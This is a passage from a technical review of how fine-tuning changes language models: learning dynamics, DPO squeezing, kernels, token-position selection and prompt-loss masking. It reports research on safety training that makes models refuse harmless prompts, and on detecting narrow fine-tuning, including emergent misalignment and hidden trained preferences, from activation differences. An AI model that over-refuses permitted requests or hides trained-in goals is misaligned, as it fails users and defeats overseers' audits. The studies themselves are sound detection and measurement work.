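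| Response to a training question | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| The answer from training | Rises throughout |
| The answer to a different training question | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
| A rephrased answer, a rejected answer, an answer from the test set or a random English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The words of the answer in random order | Falls throughout |

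Two opposing effects account for the pattern. Training on an answer raises the probability of responses with similar gradients, and most fluent English is similar enough to benefit somewhat. But the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, so making the trained answer more likely lowers the total probability of the others. The upward effect is stronger early on, but it weakens as the error term shrinks, and the responses then start to become less likely. Scrambled words have little in common with the trained answer and get almost no upward push at any stage. Consistent with this explanation, random descriptive sentences, such as one about a purple cat dancing under the stars, started to become less likely earlier than test-set answers, which share the training data's conversational style.

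The clearest off-target change is in the answers to other training questions. The model saw these answers in training, but never after the question being tested. It had partly learned to give them regardless of the question. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this is one source of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from another. Their evidence is the probabilities of given responses rather than errors the models made when writing freely.

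Texts with different meanings can still be similar in this sense, apparently through style alone. When Ren and Sutherland trained a model on answers that ChatGPT had rephrased, other ChatGPT-written text became more probable, even where the content was quite different.

### The squeezing effect

SFT always adjusts the weights to make its supervised tokens more probable. Other methods also adjust them to make some answers less probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, uses pairs of answers to train the model to make the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less probable. Ren and Sutherland observed that almost every response they tracked became less probable during DPO, often including the preferred answer.

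The lost probability had gone to whatever was already most likely under the model, which they call the squeezing effect. It follows from the error list p − y. Pushing a token down reverses the signs, so every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability, and the most probable token gains the most. The table shows one step on four tokens with a fixed hidden state of length 1 and a step size of 1.

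| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.886 |
| B | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| C | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Training the model to make D less likely, when D was already unlikely, also more than halves the probabilities of B and C. Training it to make A less likely spreads A's lost probability over the others, as expected.

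For a softmax classifier with fixed hidden states, Ren and Sutherland prove that when training pushes down one token's probability, that token always falls and the most probable of the others always rises. What happens to the rest depends on the starting probabilities. If these are all equal, the other tokens share the gain equally. The rest lose more when the starting probabilities are more uneven and when the pushed token is less probable, and a larger step strengthens the effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which applies the same analysis to models that read images, finds squeezing where the rejected answer is an "easy negative". DPO's built-in weight should fade out on such pairs, but it often doesn't fade enough.

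In the language models, eight epochs of DPO raised the summed log-probability of the most probable token at each position from −113 to −63, a larger gain than SFT had produced for the trained answer (from −130 to −90). Ren and Sutherland reduced this effect by first running SFT on the rejected answers as well, so that these answers were no longer improbable when DPO pushed them down. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained the usual way in 69 percent of comparisons, and Claude did in 60 percent.

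A loss mask of zeros and ones never trains the model to make a supervised token less likely, so masked SFT doesn't cause squeezing. Giving unwanted tokens a negative weight instead of a zero can cause squeezing, especially if the model already assigns those tokens low probability.

### Kernels measured during fine-tuning

The full kernel of a large model is too big to compute, so Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used an approximation to study why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused over 90 percent of harmful prompts, but the refusal rate on prompts that only sound harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", also rose above 20 percent.

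Lu and colleagues computed the kernel for the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether a refusal follows. The kernel between harmful prompts and harmless but alarming ones was high and stayed about the same throughout training. The effect of this single token position is enough to explain why refusals spread from the harmful prompts to the harmless ones.

Their remedy changes the kernel. Before the safety training, they train the lower layers to give the two groups of prompts different hidden states, with the later layers frozen. The same safety training then causes fewer false refusals and keeps most of its benefit. (One of their five test sets reuses the 250 harmless prompts from this first stage, so the other four are a fairer test.)

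Zhang and colleagues connect the kernel to forgetting. They taught Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, to solve jigsaw puzzles of nine pieces, a task on which it started at zero. They used SFT with three kinds of answers, and then measured how well the model could still locate objects in a picture from a description. These are the results for the version with 3 billion parameters:

| Answers used in SFT | Training steps | Puzzles solved | Objects located |
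|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 0 | 0% | 88.8% |
| Piece numbers only | 200 | 53% | 6.1% |
| Reasoning by GPT-4o, then piece numbers | 4,100 | 70% | 74.2% |
| Correct solutions from reinforcement learning | 2,670 | 70% | 84.6% |

The kernel between the training data and the older skills was much larger for the bare piece numbers than for the answers with reasoning. The bare answers did the most damage to those skills, even though they had by far the fewest supervised tokens and took the fewest steps. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token count, because the content of the answers changed too. The damage was also worst on tasks whose answers look like the puzzle's, while the score for reading documents fell much less, from 92.8 to 81.6.

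### How far the first-order picture holds

A fine-tuning run takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the kernel can change as the weights move. If the kernel hardly changes, which researchers call lazy training, a linearized model can approximate the whole run. Its predictions are the original predictions plus the starting gradients times the total change in the weights.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured how far real fine-tuning departs from its linearized version. They used LoRA to train the 125-million-parameter model RoBERTa-base on two classification tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2). They added a penalty λ that pulls the weights back toward their starting values. The gap in the table is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearized models.

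| Penalty λ | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Without a penalty, the approximation is rough. On SST-2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.54. If this is an average per review, in natural-log units, it is as large as the divergence between a model that is 99 percent sure of a label and one that is 55 percent sure of the same label. A strong penalty brings the two models closer but reduces accuracy somewhat, and a weak one widened the gap on SST-2.

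The theory behind the experiments gives an upper limit on the gap, but this limit grows with training time. The proof also assumes squared loss and plain gradient descent, while the experiments used cross-entropy and AdamW. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that earlier work found lazy behavior in some fine-tuning runs and not in others. Most of this research is about which layers to train. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) points out that such research treats the input as a single object whose tokens all contribute equally, so it doesn't account for a mask, which makes them contribute unequally. The paper instead studies tokens using a kernel for the output layer, and checks how lazy the training is on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

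Ren and Sutherland need only assume that the ranking of influences stays roughly stable, even if their sizes change. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the ranking was unstable early in training and then settled. For language models, they could track only an indirect lower bound on the kernel, and that bound stayed fairly steady. The first-order rule is therefore a reasonable guide to which predictions fine-tuning will change most, but a poor guide to exactly how much they will change.

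### Readable traces on unrelated text

If training on one subject changes predictions everywhere, some sign of that subject should be present when the model processes text about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such signs in 33 narrowly fine-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had been trained on harmful advice, which also caused emergent misalignment, and six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers, a case of subliminal learning, in which a trait passes between models through data unrelated to it.

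Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. They recorded the hidden states in the middle layer at the first five tokens, subtracted the original model's from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences at each position. They then used a tool called Patchscope to convert the average difference into likely words, and between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning subject. When they added the difference to the fine-tuned model's hidden states as it generated text, the output resembled the training data. For example, with the difference added, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

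Minder and colleagues measured how informative the differences were by giving them to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained for. Another agent could only chat with the models.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Found the broad subject | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
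| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The chat-only agent's low score shows that the shift was often hard to notice in ordinary conversation, even though the models' hidden states had shifted on all kinds of text. A change in activations does not necessarily change off-target behavior, but the experiment with added differences shows that a stronger version of the same shift does change what the model writes.

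Minder and colleagues explain the traces as overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "cake" for every input. They tested this by replacing the part of the hidden state along the average difference with its value in the original model. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models. On ordinary web text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the shift is overfitting. It did not fall for Gemma, where replacing almost any part of the hidden state did some harm.

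Under the first-order rule, such a constant shift could build up because gradients from examples on one subject share a part that accumulates over thousands of steps, while the parts that vary between examples partly cancel. A mask that kept only a few tokens about cakes in each document would probably preserve much of the shared part, though Minder and colleagues didn't test masks.

Varying the data works better. Mixing the 40,000 fine-tuning documents with as few as 4,000 samples of ordinary web text weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average scores no longer rose above the grade for naming the broad subject. Broad chat training, which uses varied data, left few or no traces even without mixing. Using fewer fine-tuning documents also weakened the traces, but the models then learned the false facts less well. Mixing had the same drawback in the smallest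 Llama model, where the smallest amount of web text tested removed the traces but also some of the facts the model was meant to learn.

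## How few token positions are enough to fine-tune a model?

Researchers have fine-tuned models by computing weight gradients from only a small share of the token positions in each text, mainly to save memory. The gradient of a weight matrix is the sum over positions of the input x_i times the error signal δ_i. The training program therefore must keep x_i for every position in every layer until the backward pass reaches that layer. These stored values, called activations, can take more memory than the weights. If the program treats δ_i as zero at most positions, it can discard their activations immediately.

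Methods of this kind both mask the loss and stop gradients at the unselected positions. This restricts training more than a loss mask alone, so these experiments are a good test of how much a model can learn from a few positions.

### One training step

Simoulin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Transformers via Token Selection*, call their version TokenTune. For a language model, a step goes as follows:

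1. Choose k positions in the text at random.
2. Split the hidden states into two groups, one for the chosen positions and one for the rest.
3. In each layer, compute queries, keys and values for both groups, but record the computation for the backward pass only in the chosen group.
4. Let the positions attend to keys and values from both groups, so that the model still reads the whole text.
5. Run both groups through the MLP, again recording only the chosen one.
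6. Add up the cross-entropy loss at the chosen positions and run the backward pass through the recorded computation.

Suppose the chosen positions in the sky example are the last two, which predict "blue" and the period. A loss mask alone would keep 19 of the 55 gradient terms, 2 diagonal and 17 off-diagonal. TokenTune keeps only 3: the two diagonal terms and the one that trains the computation at the second "is" to help predict the period. Unlike myopic training, TokenTune lets the loss at one chosen position train the computation at another, but the key and value matrices get no gradient from the unchosen positions.

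Later methods mostly change the first step, the choice of positions.

### Random and scored positions

Simoulin and colleagues first tried TokenTune on BERT-large, an older model that reads text in both directions. With 16 positions, it averaged 82.1 on the GLUE language tests, against 82.8 for full fine-tuning. However, the texts averaged only 32 tokens, and fewer than 14 in two of the seven tasks, so 16 positions often covered the whole text.

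They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a set of instructions and tested it on five question-answering benchmarks. Before this training, the model averaged 60.7. LoRA raised the average to 62.2 with all positions and 62.1 with 30 percent of them. TokenTune without LoRA scored between 60.7 and 61.5 when trained on 10 to 50 percent of positions, with no clear trend. At 10 percent, the model was no better than before training. Even LoRA with all positions gained only 1.5 points, so these benchmarks are weak evidence of how many positions are enough.

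Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TOKENSEEK*, replace the random choice with a score for each token:

score = α · log(attention received) + β · (normalized gradient)

TokenSeek gives each token a score with two parts. The first part adds up the attention that the token gets from all positions. The second adds up the entries of the loss gradient with respect to the token's hidden state just before the last layer. Computing the scores takes a forward pass over the training data and a short backward pass through the top of the network. TokenSeek then backpropagates through only the highest-scoring 10 percent of tokens in each text.

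Zeng and colleagues emphasize that Llama 3.2 1B scored 52.6 with their method and 40.8 with ordinary full fine-tuning. That baseline looks like a failed run, since it scored 26 percent on HellaSwag, where guessing among four options gives 25. The comparison also mixes two training methods, because the 52.6 comes from QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in four bits. The fairer comparison is within QLoRA:

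| Model | All positions | Random 10% | Scored 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47.66 | 46.34 | 48.45 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.13 | 49.22 | 52.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.39 | 59.31 | 60.42 |

In these experiments, training on a well-chosen tenth of the token positions worked as well as training on all of them, except in full fine-tuning of the Qwen model, where the average score fell from 48.4 to 41.9.

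### The case for the last positions

In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen propose the Token Hypothesis to explain why a few positions should be enough. According to this hypothesis, training through a single position can achieve much of what training through all of them can. In a causal model, the best positions should be the last ones, because each position reads only itself and earlier tokens.

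When a model is trained on one token position t in each of N examples, each example has a gradient of the model's output at t with respect to the weights. The inner products between all pairs of these gradients form an N × N Gram matrix, K_t, whose entries are values of the tangent kernel. If the gradients stay fixed during training, every step changes the weights by a weighted sum of the same N gradients, so the changes in the N predictions are always linear combinations of the columns of K_t. The rank of K_t, which is its number of independent columns, therefore limits how many independent ways training through position t can change these predictions. The rank can't exceed N, however many weights the model has.

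Kowsher and Chen argue that the practical limit is much lower. The eigenvalues of K_t measure how strong each independent direction is, and the effective rank compares their sum with the largest:

effective rank = sum of all eigenvalues / largest eigenvalue

This value was between 1.5 and 5.2 at every position they tested, in three models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, RoBERTa-base, it hardly changed as the number of examples increased from 30 to 2,000. They conclude that an 8-billion-parameter model trained through one position has fewer than six effective degrees of freedom.

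That conclusion is too strong. They computed K_t from the last hidden states, which give the exact kernel only if training changes nothing but the output matrix. Suppose that each example's hidden state is the sum of a vector common to all examples and a vector of its own, and that all these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. With 500 examples, the largest eigenvalue is 501 and the other 499 are all 1. The effective rank is 1,000 / 501, or about 2, and it stays near 2 for any large number of examples. Yet the matrix has 500 independent directions, and the weaker ones distinguish one example from another. The real measurements have a similar pattern. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 500 examples, it took 176 to 199 directions to account for 95 percent of the total.

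The case for late positions rests on what each position can read. Position t + 1 has access to everything that position t has, plus one more token. The theorem assumes that a fixed matrix A_t, the same for all texts, recovers the earlier hidden state from the later one:

h_t = A_t h_{t+1} + ε_t

If A_t never lengthens a vector and the error ε_t is zero, any predictions on the training examples that are reachable through position t are also reachable through position t + 1. If both conditions hold at every position, the last position alone would be enough.

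Kowsher and Chen fitted A_t on 512 texts with only rounding error. But a matrix that fits perfectly almost always exists, even for unrelated vectors, when each hidden state has more numbers than there are texts, and these states had 576 numbers in one model and 4,096 in the other. They checked the length requirement on a different matrix, whose input already contained information from h_t. Their better evidence comes from a simple classifier that uses the hidden state at one position of Llama 3. Its accuracy on new texts rose from near chance at the first position to about 80 percent at position 45, so later positions hold more usable information.

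### How many positions the experiments needed

Kowsher and Chen then trained models through the last M positions. The table gives average accuracy for Llama 3 8B on arithmetic word problems and commonsense questions, and for Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about videos. The first three columns show results for full fine-tuning.

| Positions trained | Math | Commonsense | Video | Video, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
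| 10 | 0.399 | 0.744 | 0.574 | 0.531 |
| 50 | 0.695 | 0.831 | 0.574 | 0.528 |
| 100 | 0.790 | 0.834 | 0.574 | 0.497 |
| 300 | 0.834 | 0.838 | 0.588 | 0.540 |
| 500 | 0.833 | 0.830 | 0.609 | 0.535 |
| 1,000 | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.597 | 0.563 |
| All | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.604 | 0.579 |

Fine-tuning needed 300 token positions to match the full run on math and only 50 on commonsense. On video with LoRA, it never matched the full run. The small leads over the full run are probably noise. Math and commonsense texts had at most 1,000 tokens, so the last two rows should describe the same training. Yet their math scores differ by 0.005, as much as the 300-position run's lead over the full run. On ARC-Challenge, one of the commonsense tests, they differ by 0.026. Every run used the same random seed, so there are no repeats to average over.

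The budgets may also cover more of each text than they seem. For nearly every budget, peak memory was the same on four of the five commonsense tests, which suggests that the program padded every example to a fixed length. Most science questions and grade-school math problems are far shorter than 1,000 tokens, so 300 positions at the end could include nearly the whole example.

Longer inputs are a harder test. On M3CoT, a set of reasoning questions about images, Qwen3-VL scored 0.783 with 300 positions and 0.782 with all of them. Training on 1,500 positions still used much less memory than training on all of them, so at least some inputs were longer than 1,500 tokens. LLaVA-OneVision, another image-reading model, needed 1,000 positions on the same questions. Long written answers needed even more. When Llama 3 trained on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, 2,000 positions were too few to match the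 full run's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity was 8.61 with 2,000 positions, 8.11 with 5,000 and 8.14 with all. In a second set of runs, which saved memory by recomputing activations, 2,500 positions were enough, with a perplexity of 8.10 against 8.14 for the full run.

#### Does it matter which positions?

Kowsher and Chen also compared the three selection rules on Llama 3.2 3B. These are averages over six commonsense tests:

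| Positions trained | Random | Scored | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.406 | 0.659 | 0.678 |
| 100 | 0.585 | 0.720 | 0.798 |
| 300 | 0.705 | 0.798 | 0.800 |
| 900 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.799 |

When training uses only a few positions, the last ones clearly work better than random ones, but there is a simpler explanation than the theorem. Each example ends with a very short answer. The last ten positions include it, while ten random positions usually miss it, so the model gets no training on the answer.

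A result from Zeng and colleagues doesn't fit the theorem well. In their work, the tokens with high gradient scores are mostly late ones, from the response, while those with high attention scores tend to be early. On Qwen2.5 0.5B with QLoRA, selecting tokens by gradient scores alone gave a benchmark average of 46.39, hardly better than random selection, while attention scores alone gave 48.45. This suggests that the best positions depend on the data and the test, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because the result comes from one small model tested on benchmarks other than its training task.

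### Where the theory and the procedure differ

In Kowsher and Chen's theory, one position can be enough, but in practice the models needed dozens to thousands. They explain that the theory describes what training can reach eventually, while real training has a limited number of steps and is more stable with more positions. A more basic reason is that their theory gives each example the same target at every position. This suits classification, where any position could in principle predict the label, but when a model learns to write, each position has its own target, the next token.

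A small budget therefore leaves part of a long answer out of training. If a worked solution has 200 tokens and the program trains only the last ten positions, the model practices finishing the solution but not the earlier steps. This probably explains much of the low math score with ten positions. Kowsher and Chen observe that longer supervised text needs a larger budget. To find out how many positions must carry gradient, an experiment would have to supervise the whole answer every time and vary only where the gradient stops.

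The theorem about a single position also uses the full gradient of its output, including the part that flows back through earlier positions. The procedure cuts off that part. For "blue", training through the last position alone keeps one of nine contributions. In Katz and colleagues' Messi prompt, the procedure would discard the large error signal at "Messi" unless its position was chosen. The accuracy results suggest that fine-tuning often works without such contributions, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

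With LoRA, there is a further mismatch between training and use. During training, the chosen positions use the original matrix plus the learned addition, and the others use the original matrix alone. After training, the developer merges the addition into the original matrix, so it applies at every position, including those in the prompt. Full fine-tuning doesn't have this problem because all positions use the current weights at every step.

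The mismatch might contribute to the poor video results with LoRA. Most of the gap comes from VideoMathQA, a test of mathematical questions about instructional videos, where the full run scored 0.53. Kowsher and Chen blame LoRA's limited capacity combined with the missing positions. But limited capacity should do the most harm when the fewest positions are used, and the score was 0.51 with 10 positions and 0.29 with 100. Nobody has tested whether the mismatch is responsible. It doesn't always do harm, since the same model with LoRA scored 0.676 on image questions with 300 positions and 0.669 with all.

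### Less forgetting without much smaller weight changes

Kowsher and Chen's experiment on forgetting is the most relevant for someone who wants to change one behavior and keep the rest. They fully fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult grade-school science questions, then tested it on ARC-Challenge and four other commonsense benchmarks.

| Positions trained | ARC-Challenge | Average of the other four |
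|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 0.445 | 0.620 |
| 10 | 0.662 | 0.619 |
| 25 | 0.719 | 0.617 |
| 50 | 0.761 | 0.613 |
| 100 | 0.764 | 0.605 |
| All | 0.728 | 0.554 |

The run with 100 positions scored at least as well as the full run on ARC-Challenge, and it dropped only 0.015 on the other tests, compared with 0.066 for the full run. So learning less doesn't explain its smaller drop. The run with 25 positions nearly matched the full run on ARC-Challenge and dropped only 0.003 on the other tests.

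This result is promising but needs repeating, because it comes from one model, one training task and one seed. Scores on all four benchmarks also fell by the same amount, 0.007 with 50 positions and 0.003 with 25, which is surprising because such different tests would normally vary more. All four are multiple-choice or yes/no tests, so they don't show whether the model's writing, its knowledge or its willingness to refuse requests changed.

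The cause is also uncertain. Kowsher and Chen suggest that fewer positions confine the weight update to fewer directions, but they didn't measure this in the forgetting experiment. The choice of supervised tokens may also have contributed, since it differed between runs and leaving high-perplexity tokens out of the loss can reduce forgetting without any gradient stopping.

A smaller weight update is an unlikely explanation. In a separate experiment with the same model, on yes/no questions, Kowsher and Chen measured how far each group of weight matrices had moved relative to its original size. Training through 10 positions moved every group more than four fifths as far as the full run did. Adam's rescaling of the gradient probably contributes to this. Training through few positions can thus reproduce most of a full run's effect on the task and most of its movement in the weights, so it doesn't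 guarantee a small change to the model.

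## What changes when prompt tokens are left out of the loss?

Training through a few positions is still mostly a research method for saving memory, whereas developers routinely leave the prompt out of the loss to shape what the model learns. Roitman gives the usual reasons for completion-only loss: a loss on the prompt uses part of the gradient on text the model won't have to write, such as a chatbot user's questions, and the model may memorize the prompts. Researchers now often treat the mask as a fixed part of the setup. *MathShikkha* (2026), which compares bare answers with worked solutions for teaching small models mathematics in Bangla, uses the same mask for both because a different mask would have confounded the comparison.

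Both reasons sound plausible, but they don't establish that including prompt tokens in the loss does harm. Huerta-Enochian and Ko looked for earlier studies of the question and found none.

### A small weight on the prompt

The prompt loss weight multiplies the loss on every prompt token. A weight of 0 gives completion-only loss, and a weight of 1 counts prompt tokens as much as answer tokens. OpenAI's documentation suggested that a small weight could stabilize training when answers are short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko tested this with weights of 0, 1 and eight values from 0.0005 to 0.5. With each weight, they fine-tuned two generations of the 7-billion-parameter Llama on three versions of Alpaca, a set of instructions with AI-written answers. They then evaluated the resulting 60 models on 13 benchmarks.

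The weight on prompt tokens in the loss had no clear effect in two versions of the data, where the answers averaged 3.3 and 7.8 times the length of the prompts. It did have an effect in the third version, where the answers averaged only 0.08 times the prompt length. A curve fitted to the combined scores peaked at a weight of 0.24.

That peak averages over two different patterns. On three multiple-choice tests and one short-answer test, the best weights lay between 0.01 and 0.1, and the gain was less than two points. On the two tests of long answers, scores rose until the weight was close to 1, and the gain was about 20 points. Much of this larger gain probably comes from how Huerta-Enochian and Ko made the short-answer data. They took examples with long answers and reversed them, so that the prompt contained the original answer and the model had to guess the question. A loss on such a prompt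 trains the model to write the original long answer, which helps it on the long-answer tests. Training on prompts written by users would not have this benefit.

Their measurements of the weights are more relevant to narrow fine-tuning. On the short-answer data, the model's weights stayed closest to their starting values when the prompt had a small nonzero loss weight. They moved much farther when the loss weight was below 0.0005 or above 0.1. Full masking, which trains on the fewest tokens, did not produce the smallest weight update.

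Huerta-Enochian and Ko attribute the benefits to this smaller movement at low prompt-loss weights and to less memorization at high ones. The models could reproduce most of the training answers at weights up to about 0.1, but fewer at higher weights. OpenAI's explanation fits the results less well, since the training loss fluctuated more at small nonzero weights than at zero. All the main runs used a single random seed, so the exact best weight is uncertain.

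### Full loss on the prompt

*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared completion-only loss with a loss on both prompt and answer that left out only the template tokens marking who is speaking. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The first pair of columns gives the average score over 18 standard language tasks, and the second gives the share of answers that an AI judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

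| Training data | Tasks, answer only | Tasks, prompt and answer | Preferred, answer only | Preferred, prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 45.3 | 47.5 | 16.3% | 19.5% |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 46.6 | 49.0 | 13.4% | 15.1% |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 45.5 | 48.0 | 21.5% | 30.8% |
| LESS TyDiQA | 48.2 | 48.7 | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| LESS MMLU Chat | 47.2 | 47.8 | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| LESS BBH ICL | 48.3 | 49.2 | 36.2% | 44.2% |
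| LIMA | 48.8 | 49.6 | 33.1% | 32.9% |

Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 49.3 on the 18 tasks. Fine-tuning with completion-only loss lowered that average for all seven datasets. Including the prompt in the loss made the drop smaller for six of them and produced a slight gain for LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples. Training on more tokens therefore did less damage to the model's other skills, though a developer might expect the narrower loss to do less.

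Shi and colleagues attribute this to reduced overfitting. After training on LIMA, the model with the prompt loss had a higher loss on the training answers than the completion-only model (1.45 against 1.37), but a lower loss on answers from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32). The benefit was largest with long prompts and short answers, or with few training examples. In those cases, the answers contain little text to learn from, and the model can soon memorize them.

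They also tried to protect the old skills more directly, by penalizing departures from the original model's predictions. With the 9,000 Dolly examples, this penalty raised the task average from 45.5 to 49.3, almost exactly the level before fine-tuning. But it also removed nearly all of the new behavior, and the share of the model's answers preferred in a comparison with GPT-4 fell from 2.28 to 0.04 percent. The prompt loss preserved less of the old performance but let the model learn to answer.

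### Separate weights for prompt and answer

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied the loss weights on both the prompt and the answer, a method they call weighted instruction tuning. Each weight could be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which gave 35 combinations after excluding the one where both were zero. They trained five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets using every combination, for a total of 525 runs, and averaged the scores on five benchmarks.

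Chatterjee and colleagues tested 15 pairings of model and dataset, and completion-only loss didn't come first for any of them. The best combination of prompt and answer weights for each pairing beat it by an average of 6.55 percent in relative terms. Six of the gains were above 10 percent, and the other nine were below 5 percent. The largest took Mistral 7B from 53.2 to 64.0 points. They recommend a prompt weight of 0 to 0.5 and an answer weight of 0.5 to 1.

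These figures overstate the method's advantage because they compare the best of 35 runs with one fixed run, and use the same benchmarks both to pick the best run and to measure its lead. If all 35 combinations were equally good and differed only by noise, there would still be about a 65 percent chance that completion-only loss ranked first in none of the 15 pairings. The recommended ranges are also wide. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best answer weight for each individual benchmark was between 0.4 and 1 in 73 percent of cases, but 69 percent of the combinations have an answer weight in that range.

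One of the winning combinations suggests how noisy the scores are. For Mistral on the largest dataset, the best combination had a prompt weight of zero, so its loss was completion-only loss multiplied by a constant. Adam-family optimizers largely cancel such a constant, yet this combination scored one point higher than completion-only loss.

Chatterjee and colleagues then trained all the models a second time, with DPO. This gives a fairer comparison because they didn't select new winners afterward. The combinations that had won before DPO were still 2.4 percent ahead of completion-only loss after it. A moderate loss on the prompt probably helps a little on average, and in some cases a lot, but the experiment can't determine the best weights precisely.

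Chatterjee and colleagues also report that the best prompt weight rises as answers get longer. This seems to contradict earlier work by Huerta-Enochian and Ko and by Shi and colleagues, who saw the most benefit from training on prompt tokens when answers were short compared with prompts. But the correlation Chatterjee and colleagues report, 0.50, comes from only three datasets. With three points and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 0.5 or 1 in either direction, so 0.50 is hardly evidence of a trend.

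### Training on answers without their questions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) went further than loss masking and deleted the prompt from the input as well. Their method, response tuning, trains the model on the answers from LIMA with an empty string in place of each question.

They also tried single-task fine-tuning, with ordinary pairs of prompts and answers from one narrow field. Each model then answered a broad range of instructions, and an AI judge compared its answers with those of a model fine-tuned on LIMA in the usual way. A model as good as the LIMA model would win 50 percent of the time.

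| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without questions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Math word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The response-tuned models did nearly as well as the ordinary ones, although their fine-tuning never paired an answer with a question. Apparently they had learned to connect the two in pretraining. To check, Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the right answer for an instruction than to an answer for some other instruction. Llama did so 80 percent of the time before any fine-tuning and 77 percent after instruction tuning. The untuned model could already match answers to questions, but it rarely wrote anything in the form of an answer.

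Answers that begin by restating the question seem unlikely to explain this result. Fewer than a tenth of LIMA's answers do so, and after Hewitt and colleagues approximately removed these restatements, response-tuned OLMo still won 43 percent of the time.

The single-task results are a clear case of off-target change. A model trained only on poems could explain in prose how US states got their names. The models kept to their training style mainly on prompts that resembled the training data, with small traces elsewhere. For instance, the math-trained model often ended ordinary answers with four hash marks and a number, which is how its training data marked a solution. The chess-trained model was the exception, since almost every output was a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because games begin with so few different moves that the openings are highly predictable.

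To find out how simple the necessary change could be, they wrote three rules by hand and, without any training, multiplied Llama's next-token probabilities by those from the rules.

1. Make the end of the answer more likely as the answer gets longer.
2. Raise or lower the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. For example, the rule makes "I" and "should" less likely, because the untuned model used such words to refuse requests.
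3. Make tokens that already occur in the answer less likely.

With all three rules, Llama won 24.4 percent of comparisons, about as many as after training on math problems. Without the first rule it won 10.4 percent, without the second 16.3 percent and without the third 14.3 percent. This means that a small, uniform shift in the probabilities can bring out a broad behavior the model already has. It doesn't mean that fine-tuning teaches the model the same three rules, because Hewitt and colleagues chose them by trial on separate prompts.

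The win rates measure which answer a judge prefers, and even at 43 percent, training with the questions has a consistent advantage. Llama's pretraining data may also have included instructions with answers. OLMo is the better test because its developers did not deliberately include such data.

Chatterjee and colleagues later computed the loss on the prompts alone instead. On their largest dataset, this improved the models on all five benchmarks except the one that rates conversational answers. On the two smaller datasets, the models improved mostly at following precise instructions about format. So a model can get better at following instructions even when the mask excludes every answer.

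Instruction following thus seems easy to bring out in many ways, so it's a poor test of what a prompt mask does. This is also a reason to be cautious about narrow training, and Hewitt and colleagues advise developers to test a model fine-tuned for one task as thoroughly as they would a general-purpose chatbot.

### Reading a token without learning to write it

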